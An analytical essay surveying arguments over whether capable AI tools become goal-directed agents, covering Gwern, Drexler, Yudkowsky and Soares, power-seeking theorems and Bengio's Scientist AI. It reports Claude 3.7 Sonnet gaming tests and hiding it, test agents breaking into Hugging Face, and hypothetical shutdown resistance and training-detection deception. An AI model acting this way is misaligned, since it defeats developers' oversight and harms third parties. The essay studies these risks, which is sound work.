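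*Tools want to become agents* raises the problem that a very capable planner is itself an available resource. If someone asks it for the best plan that uses the resources available, that plan may be to let the planner run the mission. The managers could refuse, but a rival agency might accept.

### Gwern's case that tools become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that this sort of pressure will turn tools into agents almost everywhere. Gwern is answering Holden Karnofsky's idea that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide what to do. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the best action. Gwern objects that people want to reach their destination without driving, not to get good advice about a route.

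Human review also takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI system gets faster. Suppose the system works on a job for 90 minutes and a person checks the result for 10, so the check takes a tenth of the total time. If the system could do its part in 10 minutes, the same check would take half.

| Speed of the AI system | AI work | Human checking | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
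| As now | 90 min | 10 min | 100 min | 10% |
| 10 times faster | 9 min | 10 min | 19 min | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 0.9 min | 10 min | 10.9 min | 92% |

However fast the machine becomes, the job never takes less than 10 minutes, so a competitor who drops the check eventually wins by a wide margin. The check may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mainly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

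Gwern's second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. A medical trial that shifts patients towards the more promising treatments as results come in can find the best one faster than a trial with fixed groups. A network can also choose which examples to train on, which parts of an image to examine closely and how long to compute. Gwern adds that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

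The economic argument is much stronger than this one. Gwern counts even the attention mechanism inside a language model as a kind of action, and a system that selects its own training examples needn't care about anything outside its training. These examples show that making choices helps a system learn, but not that it needs lasting goals in the world. The best possible agent can always act as a tool, but, as Gwern acknowledges, a real one would need enough data to learn when to stop acting. Language models also get much of their ability from pre-training, without choosing what they learn from.

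Drexler also answers the economic argument. He agrees that people will hand over decisions where speed is crucial, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares. But he thinks quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions, and that a machine able to make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options. A person in a hurry could choose among them by instinct. Leaders also like to keep their authority. This is plausible for a president or a chief executive, but most work involves neither split-second nor strategic decisions. A firm might let an AI system approve refunds, then reorder stock, then set prices, without ever making a decision that feels like giving up control.

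Firms are interested in agents. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) cites a survey published in 2025 by IBM and the polling company Morning Consult, in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing them. The survey shows that the pressure Gwern describes exists, but not how much work firms have handed over to agents. Its respondents were people whose job is to build AI, and a developer who is exploring agents may have nothing in use.

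The spread of products called agents does not settle the dispute either. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* claims that "agentic" workflows support Drexler's account because they organize models around tasks rather than letting them pursue aims of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the opposite conclusion in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, where they write that companies are trying to make AI agentic because users want it. Both could be right about the products. To know who is right about the danger, we would need to know how long these systems keep a goal and how they respond to obstacles.

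### When the task is long

Drexler's account is hardest to defend for long tasks. An AI translator finishes in seconds, so it has almost no reason to protect itself. But suppose an online shop asks an AI system to keep its website running for a year. The work is still a service, because the goal comes from a client and ends on a fixed date. For that year, though, the system can do its job only if it stays running, keeps its passwords and has enough computing power. These are the instrumental goals Bostrom described.

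Drexler would divide the job among services. One watches for faults, another diagnoses them and a third makes repairs. Each task ends within minutes or hours, and people would decide whether to renew the arrangement. This might work well for a website, where faults are fairly independent. It is harder for a job such as negotiating a merger, where today's concession makes sense only as part of a plan for next month, so some part of the system has to keep track of the plan. That part could be a person, as Drexler prefers, but Gwern's argument about cost applies to that person too.

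A participant in the discussion of *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* accepts that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time, unless somebody gives them a prompt or scaffolding designed to produce such preferences. That exception covers many of the products that firms want for long jobs. Such a product may have a lasting goal even if the model inside it doesn't. It still fits Drexler's description of a system that acts when asked, but his reason for expecting such systems not to seek resources or resist interruption no longer applies. It might be safer to build systems that don't act at all, and Yoshua Bengio, another computer scientist, plans to build one that explains the world without acting in it.

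### Systems that please people too well

Drexler doesn't think his kind of AI would be safe. *The Resource Frame* names the main danger as AI systems becoming very good at pleasing people, which will happen if people select them as they select dogs. Social media companies trained their algorithms to hold people's attention. The algorithms succeeded, and Drexler blames them for addiction, polarisation and a weaker shared sense of reality. No machine rebelled or pursued a secret aim. YouTube itself wanted people to keep watching. Gwern uses the company as an example of a firm replacing a tool with something closer to an agent.

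Competition also threatens Drexler's solution to the problem of the alarming adviser. Developers could score advice on what happens if people follow it, but customers choose between advisers and may prefer one that flatters them. In 2019, Drexler expected the most popular systems to offer seductive rather than valuable advice unless something counteracted the pressure, and he warned that advanced AI would have enormous scope to please the people it harms.

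Drexler's account is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence is good or bad only because of how people use it. He wrote that AI services are neutral in themselves and that bad actors could misuse them, which is the usual tool view. But somebody who spends five hours a night with a flattering chatbot isn't misusing it, and the company that made it may have intended no harm. The problem comes from what the developer chose to reward, so rules that apply only to users wouldn't address it. Drexler proposes no remedy in either version of the essay. He lists why giving people what they want can be catastrophic among the subjects he has yet to address.

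## Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training for hard tasks produces goals

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a system trained to succeed at hard enough tasks will end up pursuing goals, and probably not the ones its developers intended. Drexler worries more about developers rewarding AI systems for pleasing people, and the systems becoming too good at it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, training for results won't produce the highly capable systems without goals of their own that Drexler hopes for.

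### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, just as we might define an engine as anything that turns other kinds of energy into motion. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book, divides this work into prediction, which means anticipating what will happen, and steering, which means bringing about one outcome instead of another. The stock market predicts companies' results, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, though the two have almost nothing in common internally.

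Yudkowsky and Soares think there is roughly one right way to judge predictions, which is to check them against what happens. But the scoring rule must be chosen carefully. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance of rain. She does best by claiming to be certain of rain if her score is the probability she gave to whatever happened, but by reporting 80% if her score is the logarithm of that probability.

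| Chance of rain she reports | Average score using the probability | Average score using its natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.62 | −0.53 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

(The supplement gives 0.64 instead of 0.68 in a similar example because its sum omits the cases where the less likely outcome occurs.) Other scoring rules also reward honesty, but only logarithmic scores give the same total whether we ask about rain and wind together or separately. AI developers use scores of this kind to train models to predict. As two predictors with the same information improve, their forecasts become more alike because both are predicting the same events.

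Steering differs from prediction because someone or something has to set the destination. Two equally skilled generals may fight on opposite sides of a war. More data and computing power will usually correct a model's mistaken predictions, but if its destination is mistaken, they will only help the system get there.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore agree with the tool view that intelligence is separable from particular ends. In *Orthogonality*, they argue that the calculations someone would use to make and sell tiny titanium cubes, only to feed a family, could also direct a machine that does whatever leads to the most cubes. They add that this does not show how easy it is to instil any particular goal.

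Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with the tool view about whether a very capable system can lack goals. *Resources for Chapter 3* summarises their claim that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make the AIs want things. By "want" they mean only that a system reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, even if it feels nothing. On this view, a very capable system could work for any client, like the hired chemist, but it couldn't be like the pharmacology handbook, which has no goals.

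Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a system that only predicts would not avoid this, because good predictions take work. To predict how a material behaves, a system may need to design an experiment, and partway through it may discover that it needs stronger magnets. Even deciding what to think about next takes strategy. They are probably right that a superb predictor would have to choose its own steps. As with Gwern's networks that select their own training examples, though, those choices could all be aimed at answering the question, and the system need not have goals for what happens after it answers.

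### How a long task could produce wants

Soares set out the main argument in 2023, in reply to people who thought language models had turned out not to want much. He said that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that this was more or less the same fact as their not wanting much.

The argument starts from the number of ways a long project can unfold. If a project has 20 stages and each can turn out in three ways, a complete plan would have to cover 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of events. For many of them, the planner would also have to work out in advance what some surprising result meant. Nobody can write down such a plan at the start, so whatever carries out the project has to look at what happened and find a new route to the same result. A system that drifted towards a different target after each setback would hardly ever finish.

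*The Road to Wanting* describes the same ability developing in animals. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915 that a digger wasp leaves her cricket at the entrance while she inspects her burrow. When he moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and he repeated this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp overcame this obstacle after two or three tries by abandoning the fixed routine and taking the cricket straight in.

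Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison between two drivers. One memorises directions between 50 places in a town, which takes 2,450 sets, one for each starting point and destination, and a single closed road may invalidate dozens of them. The other learns the map and can work out any route, including one around the closure. Natural selection kept favouring animals with more general methods like this, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to do the same.

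Yudkowsky and Soares are referring to reinforcement learning. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, they point out that ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word, yet it often steers towards a different punchline because its training discouraged swearing. If developers reward a model for finishing long projects, they will strengthen whatever helps it finish, including a tendency to keep looking for ways around obstacles. MIRI even calls solving problems over a long period "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour.

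The disposition might be directed at something the developers didn't intend. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, another of the book's supplements, uses the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner, and any of these preferences would get the barn painted. The differences would show only in a new situation, perhaps once the AI was much more intelligent. Soares adds that by then it would be very good at removing obstacles, including anyone trying to switch it off.

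Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but didn't produce people who care mainly about doing so. In an informal online poll, they asked whether people would pay $1 for a million children to be born with one of their chromosomes each. People have 46 chromosomes, so in genetic terms this is like having about 21,700 children. Nearly half of the more than 1,500 respondents said no. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing". The comparison shows that selection for one result can produce motives aimed at others. But it may exaggerate the problem, because developers can test a model and retrain it, which nobody could do with early humans.

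### Goals that somebody else can change

The weakest point in Soares's argument is the inference that a system that can get past obstacles will have a goal that people can't easily change. His critics point out that a language model will already suggest ways around obstacles if someone asks it to. If asked how to get as much as possible of X, it looks for ways to do that, and it will do the same for Y if the request changes. Such a system pursues goals in Soares's sense, but its goal changes with the instructions, and people can often read the reasoning it writes down.

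They also suggest a way to train systems for long projects without rewarding the final result. A person could review the system's work every hour and rate how promising it looked for an objective six months away. The system might learn to take steps that reviewers approve of without ever acquiring a six-month goal. The project would still have that goal, just as a company can pursue a ten-year plan with employees who care mainly about this week's work. This might be slower than rewarding the final result, and reviewers can be fooled, but nobody has shown that it must fail.

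Soares's defenders answer that a system whose goals people can see and change still has goals. This is true, but it makes his conclusion less frightening. His definition of wanting covers a contractor who works hard on one job and cheerfully takes a different one tomorrow, but his warning about shutdown is about one who refuses to leave. As we saw with Drexler's website example, a system can have reasons to protect itself during a long job even when it is pursuing a goal someone else gave it, so the warning partly applies until the job ends. Whether it applies after that depends on whether training has also given the system lasting goals of its own.

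The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes a system's design objective, which is what people or evolution selected it to do well, from the goals the system itself has. An ant helps run a complicated colony without any idea of what a colony is for, so it meets a design objective without having the corresponding goal. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction about Deep Blue. Its engineers wanted scientific fame and promotion within IBM, but the machine only searched for good chess moves.

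A system could therefore do well in training because it has the intended goal, because it has another goal that leads to the same behaviour, or because it has useful habits and no real goal. Yudkowsky and Soares think habits alone won't be enough for really hard tasks. Ngo is less sure. He regards agency as a set of abilities, including making long plans and adapting them, and thinks a system acquires these abilities only if its training selects for them. He can imagine a language model that has none of them but answers questions no human can answer. But he expects training in complicated, open-ended environments to encourage them, and thinks businesses will prefer that kind of training because it makes more useful systems.

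Developers now train models to act as agents, the route on which Ngo and Soares most nearly agree. Some of the results look like goals other than the one developers intended. If Anyone Builds It describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2025, sometimes cheated at programming by writing programs that returned exactly the answers the tests expected but did not work in general. Users reported that it sometimes hid the cheating in other files. Neither Anthropic nor the users wanted this. The behavior is good evidence that training can reward something other than what developers want, but a habit of passing tests by any available means would explain it about as well as a lasting goal would.

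### The agent that pays to go in circles

Yudkowsky's older argument that advanced AI will have goals doesn't depend on the details of training. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with C and 100 in cash. It pays 1 to swap C for B, another 1 to swap B for A, and another 1 to swap A for C. Now it has C again, but only 97 in cash. If it repeats this cycle, which philosophers call a money pump, it will have C and 70 in cash after 30 swaps.

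An agent can avoid being exploited like this if its preferences are coherent, which means roughly that they fit together without going in circles. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern generalizes this idea. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or behaves as if it has beliefs about how probable events are and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Inefficiency can involve losses other than money. A fox that jumps for some grapes, misses, decides they must be sour, and later refuses to buy them cheaply has either wasted energy or missed out on grapes. If training and competition remove such waste, a highly capable machine should look like it has a utility function, which sounds very much like having a goal.

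Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, objected that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives a value of 1 to exactly what the agent does and 0 to everything else. By that measure, a creature that just twitches is doing perfectly. So is the agent in the money pump, if it values the pleasure of making 30 swaps. It looks foolish only because we assume that it cares about its cash and which item it ends up with. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that the coherence arguments don't exclude any behaviour, so we can't predict from them alone that a system will have goals in the ordinary sense. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo found Shah broadly correct but thought the issue more complicated than Shah had suggested.

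Katja Grace replied in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that there is still some pressure towards goals. Once a system cares a little about what happens in the world, inconsistencies make it lose things it cares about. The system, or whoever is improving it, has a reason to remove them, and doing so makes its behaviour more like the steady pursuit of a goal. She suspected that this pressure disappears for a system with no goals at all and was unsure how strong it is otherwise. Shah mostly agreed, but said he objected to an earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals.

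The argument about long tasks can be read as an attempt to supply that step. Coherence is no reason to think a system cares about outcomes, but rewarding it for outcomes might make it care. The case for goals then depends on how developers train their systems, which can't be derived from a theorem about preferences.

### Would a system with goals seek power?

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that advanced systems acquire goals nobody chose, the threat those systems pose to us would depend partly on instrumental convergence, especially on whether most goals give a system reason to seek power.

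Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems on this in 2021. In a simple example, a robot reaches a junction where turning left leads to one room and turning right lets it choose between two others. If each of the three rooms is equally likely to be its favourite, the robot will turn right two times out of three, because that keeps more options open.

The theorems apply to much more complicated cases, but they rest on fairly specific assumptions, as Christian Tarsney explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The agent moves forever among a finite number of states and gets a reward that depends on the state. It maximises the total, with later rewards counting for less. Turner and colleagues work out what holds for "most" goals by considering how the rewards could be shuffled among the states. A related theorem, which Soares wrote with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, assumes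 a world split into separate regions, with set rules for how resources in each region produce more. None of these theorems establishes what goals a particular trained system has. For example, if developers reliably trained the robot to prefer the room on the left, it would turn left.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who doubts that power is a convergent goal, also warns against making the claim true by definition. If "power" means being able to achieve your ends without drawbacks, it is obviously useful, but real power usually has drawbacks and risks. He also distinguishes between power being useful and agents pursuing it. Many people would find a larger house useful but never try to get one.

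Tarsney tries to find what is right in the claim while assuming as little as possible about goals. He imagines an agent whose goals are chosen at random, without favouring any outcome, and which always picks the option with the best expected result. One position gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other does and more. He proves that the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and is almost certain to do so if that position expands its options in every direction.

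The result gives some support to familiar examples of instrumental convergence. An agent that survives can still choose to do nothing, which is the only option a destroyed agent has, and an agent that gets free information can always ignore it. But most real choices close off some options while opening others, so one position rarely offers every option the other does.

Tarsney also proves that when there are three or more possible outcomes, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what these agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half and leaves each of the others at one-sixth.

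| | Rule out one outcome | Raise the chance of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average result for an agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Average result for an agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the single bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the single good one. We can't say which position most agents would choose until we know which kind of agent is more common.

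This uncertainty matters less if an agent has a chance of nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. But the agent could also lose what it already expects to get. Suppose total control is worth 1 to it and a failed attempt is worth 0. If it expects a result worth 0.9 without seizing control, it will try only if the chance of failure is below 10%. If it expects 0.2, it will accept any chance of failure below 80%. An agent that expects to do well anyway would therefore be much less likely to gamble. Tarsney also expects the argument to be less predictive in a world where many powerful agents keep each other in check.

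More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would go along with any topping the others suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. They come into conflict when they want different toppings and won't give way.

These results make the threat depend on the agent's goals. Tarsney thinks that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry, but he doesn't claim that its goals would be close to random. People will choose its training, which might make it much safer than an agent with random goals. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about training, it might not be safe at all.

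### Do computers want anything?

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejects the argument at a much earlier step. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to the book, he writes that a computer has no desires and follows simple instructions, reading its input and memory and producing output. He accepts that we often can't work out from a program's code what it will do. Rice's theorem shows that no general method for this exists. But he thinks our inability to understand a program isn't evidence that it wants something. If an AI seems to pursue a goal, he attributes this to its training, not to independent agency. He worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it when they shouldn't.

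Fortnow is right that complexity isn't evidence of desire, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't infer wants from complexity, and they define wanting so that it requires no feelings. They could agree that goal-seeking behaviour is a product of training, since that is their own explanation of it. One of Fortnow's readers asked whether he thinks human brains do something fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, following simple instructions at the lowest level doesn't rule out having goals at a higher one. Fortnow's point has more force against careless language. Once we say a system "wants" to finish a task, we can easily start imagining that it also wants to live or resents its developers, which would need separate evidence.

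### Longer tasks and a break-in

Soares's argument links ability at long tasks to wantlike behaviour, and AI models have become better at long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to 50%, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 3½ minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

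METR cautions that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the true figure could be well above that. Developers have also released more capable models since. The earlier figures are uncertain too. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) reported a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. And a 50% success rate means the model fails at half the tasks of that length, which would be unacceptable in most jobs.

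The main limitation of METR's results for the argument about goals is that METR measures whether models succeed at tasks, not whether they want anything. A model that completes a 16-hour task has presumably overcome some obstacles, so Soares can say that his prediction is coming true. His critics can say that the model did as it was told and stopped when it finished, so models have become good at long tasks without acquiring goals of their own.

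Researchers have begun to test some of these dispositions. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence, adaptability and dexterity come before success at long tasks. Models' scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks. This fits Soares's picture, but better models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability in particular led to the higher SWE-bench scores. An adaptable system may also use its adaptability to pursue whatever goal someone gives it.

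In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

This incident illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's argument very well. The agents had a task, and they treated another company's security as an obstacle. They also pursued something related to the score and not anything OpenAI wanted from them, much as the painter of the barn might want approving looks. A defender of the tool view would call the incident a serious malfunction, because the goal came from the test, people had designed both the test and the safeguards that failed, and METR's conclusion gives no sign that the agents wanted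 anything unconnected with the test. Drexler would probably add that this kind of agency comes from a particular set-up, which engineers can change.

Both accounts fit what METR concluded about the motive, because the whole incident took place during a test. The accounts differ on what such agents would do after the test ended, or if someone explained the scorer to them and gave them other work. On Drexler's account, the agents would not pursue the matter further. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect more capable agents to keep pursuing something, though they don't claim to know what.

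## Bengio's plan for a system that explains but does not act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio shares Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that rewarding AI systems for results can give them goals nobody chose, so he wants to build a system without such rewards. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and predict events without preferring one outcome to another. He told TIME, in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, that we don't need agents to get the benefits of AI.

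In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio said that intelligence can serve very bad goals, whether they belong to people or to the AI. So he agrees with the tool view that intelligence isn't tied to particular goals. But his plan also requires that a system can be very intelligent without having any goals, more like a handbook than a chemist.

### Explaining people instead of imitating them

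Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, say that a system's agency depends on its intelligence, its goal-directedness and its affordances (the actions open to it). A brilliant person who is conscious but completely paralysed has no affordances and so can't change anything. Taking away a machine's affordances is harder than it sounds, because even a program on an isolated computer can affect the world through the people who read its answers. LawZero therefore wants to limit goal-directedness as well, while letting intelligence grow.

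A language model trained only to imitate human writing may still pick up the writers' goals, such as staying alive or gaining power, as Drexler acknowledges. Bengio and colleagues find this more worrying than he does, because a machine with ordinary human selfishness could also have superhuman abilities and many copies of itself.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for an AI to learn from human writing without imitating it. Suppose the training data includes a novel in which a robot begs its owner not to switch it off. An ordinary language model learns that such pleas tend to follow in such scenes. Before the Scientist AI saw the passage, another program would turn it into a record that a certain novelist wrote those words in a certain year. The Scientist AI would then have to explain why she wrote them, which requires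 understanding the fear of death but not acting it out. A factual claim such as "The Earth is flat" likewise becomes a record that somebody said it, and the system separately estimates whether it is true. Only direct measurements, proofs and program outputs go in as facts.

The system has two parts. One proposes explanations of the data, and the other estimates how probable those explanations and other statements are. Suppose a company reports that its new drug lowers blood pressure. The drug may work, or it may not work and the company ran a bad trial. Suppose the system gives these explanations probabilities of 70% and 30%, and estimates that a second trial would find a benefit with probability 90% if the drug works and 20% if it doesn't. The overall probability that the second trial finds a benefit is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. Developers would not train either part to make the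 second trial succeed.

Scientists could ask such a system for hypotheses and experiments to test them. Developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates how much harm an AI agent's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues also hope it could help researchers work out how to build even more intelligent systems safely.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

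Sometimes a prediction changes what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of a run this month. In a run, so many depositors withdraw their money that the bank runs out of cash. Depositors ignore any published forecast below 30%, but a forecast of 30% or more makes them panic and raises the chance to 99%. The table shows how several forecasts would do on the logarithmic score described earlier, which rewards honesty as long as a forecast can't affect the outcome.

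| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | −0.47 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 50% | 99% | −0.69 |
| 99% | 99% | −0.06 |

The forecasts of 10% and 99% are both accurate once published, but 99% scores better because a nearly certain event is easier to predict than a less certain one. If developers kept adjusting a system based on how its published forecasts turned out, they could teach it to announce 99%. It would become more accurate by causing bank runs, even if it had no goal concerning banks. This is steering, because training has favoured the forecast for its effect on depositors. A system that only predicts would work out what each announcement leads to without favouring any of them.

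In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system for a forecast about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything. Here the forecast would be a 10% chance of a bank run, which stays accurate when published because it is about the imagined world. But if depositors panicked at any figure above 5%, publishing the 10% would cause a run, so the correct answer to the question would mislead everyone about the real world.

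In the more elaborate 2026 plan, developers train the system on a fixed set of data, so what happens after it publishes a forecast never affects its training. They can include those events in the data for a later version, but only as ordinary observations. They also can't choose between versions by seeing which did best in use. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. The system treats publication as an action and predicts its effects. For example, it can predict that announcing a 10% chance of a bank run would lead to a 10% chance of one, and that announcing 99% would lead to a 99% chance. Separate software, with rules that people can read, then looks for a forecast that will still be accurate after publication. If there are several, it can choose the one with the least predicted harm.

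A guardrail also compares publishing the forecast with staying silent. Silence leaves the odds of a run at 1 to 9, while announcing 99% raises them to 99 to 1, which is 891 times as high, so the guardrail would withhold that forecast. It would allow a forecast of 10%, which leaves the odds unchanged. With the more nervous depositors, 99% is the only forecast that stays accurate, so the guardrail would publish nothing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison works only if silence is safe. Depositors who knew how the guardrail worked might treat silence as a warning.

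So the complete system does choose forecasts partly for their effects, but it uses a written rule that people can inspect. The rule still has to be a good one. For example, a rule to publish whichever accurate forecast has the best expected score would be explicit, but following it without the guardrail would cause the run.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Roughly, if two futures were equally probable under the system's starting assumptions, swapping them should make no difference to training. In one of their examples, a point moves one step left or right along a line at each turn, and the probability of a step to the right becomes whatever the system forecasts, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. A forecaster could therefore influence where the point goes while every forecast is accurate. Left and right are mirror images, so a forecaster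 that respects the symmetry can't steer the point towards +5 from both sides. But it could still steer the point towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries there are, and the 2026 paper doesn't work out how many a realistic case would have.

### The chance of a dangerous predictor

Even if nobody rewards a system for steering, training might produce a dangerous one by accident. The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty* limits the probability of this:

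$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

The randomly initialised predictors that training could start from can be sorted into groups whose members do about equally well on the training objective. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction of dangerous predictors in a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

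In a press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero described the chance as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. But nobody can compute C or R in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would take many mistakes that fit together. In one example, the system checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and harming 100 users would take 100 wrongly approved messages per user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

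Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative and say the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real mistakes of this kind would probably be far from independent, because a predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might approve all 10,000 messages for the same reason. They accept that one systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous, but expect misunderstandings that lead to a particular harm to be rare. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes due to lack of data, or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

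LawZero has published mostly requirements for the Scientist AI, which it is still building. The 2026 paper doesn't include a finished method for turning raw text into records of who said what. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate the system's core components.

LawZero's researchers have also experimented on existing language models. They report that models from three families could tell, often with perfect accuracy, which sentence they had been reading when researchers disrupted their internal activity. Developers use one of these disruptions, called dropout, during training, so a model might be able to notice when it is being trained. If it had hidden goals, it could behave well during training and differently afterward. This risk makes building a system without hidden goals more attractive than relying on tests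 to find them.

### From an agent to a model, but not back

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that does well enough at many multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, meaning roughly how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Their proof does not show the reverse, that a system that understands the world this well is already halfway to being an agent.

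The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. The agent sees the current state completely and has at least two actions. It receives a goal as an input, like the hired chemist, and always acts the same way given the same goal and history. A goal can be a sequence of up to n smaller goals, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe what it does under different goals can then estimate each probability P, with an error of at most

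$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an action works half the time, and the agent is at least 90% as successful as the best possible agent. If the agent can handle sequences of 51 goals, we can estimate the action's chance of working to within about 11 percentage points. With sequences of 501 goals, the error falls to about 3 points.

The proof includes a method for extracting the model by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, we might want to know how often a robot's usual grip holds a wet glass. We tell it to try the grip 100 times, but first to choose what counts as success by pressing a button: red for 70 or fewer holds, blue for more than 70. A capable robot presses the button that gives it the better chance of success. We then repeat this with other numbers in place of 70. If the robot switches from blue to red at around 80, we can tell without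 looking inside it that it is acting as if the grip holds about 80% of the time.

Richens and colleagues also proved that the method recovers nothing useful from an agent that optimizes only for the next step. Even an agent that plans further ahead may have a poor model of rare events, such as bank runs, because it could do well at most goals without a good one. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to cases where the agent can't see everything and chance plays a part.

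The theorem shows that a capable agent needs a model, but it leaves open whether a model must be an agent. Someone who can drive all over a town must know its streets, yet a street map can't drive. The theorem even helps Bengio's case in one respect, because in these simple environments we could write down what an agent knows as a table of probabilities, which has no goals. But a planning program needs only a model and a goal to choose its actions, so anyone who had a Scientist AI would probably have the harder of the two parts needed to make an agent.

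### Putting the predictor in a loop

Suppose a manager asks the Scientist AI which action is most likely to make her company the market leader. She takes that action, reports what happened and asks again. She and the system together form an agent, as in Armstrong's argument about oracles, and a short program could replace her. Bengio and colleagues described this loop in 2025 and accepted that it could lead to a loss of control. They said preventing it would take guardrails, tight security around the system, and laws.

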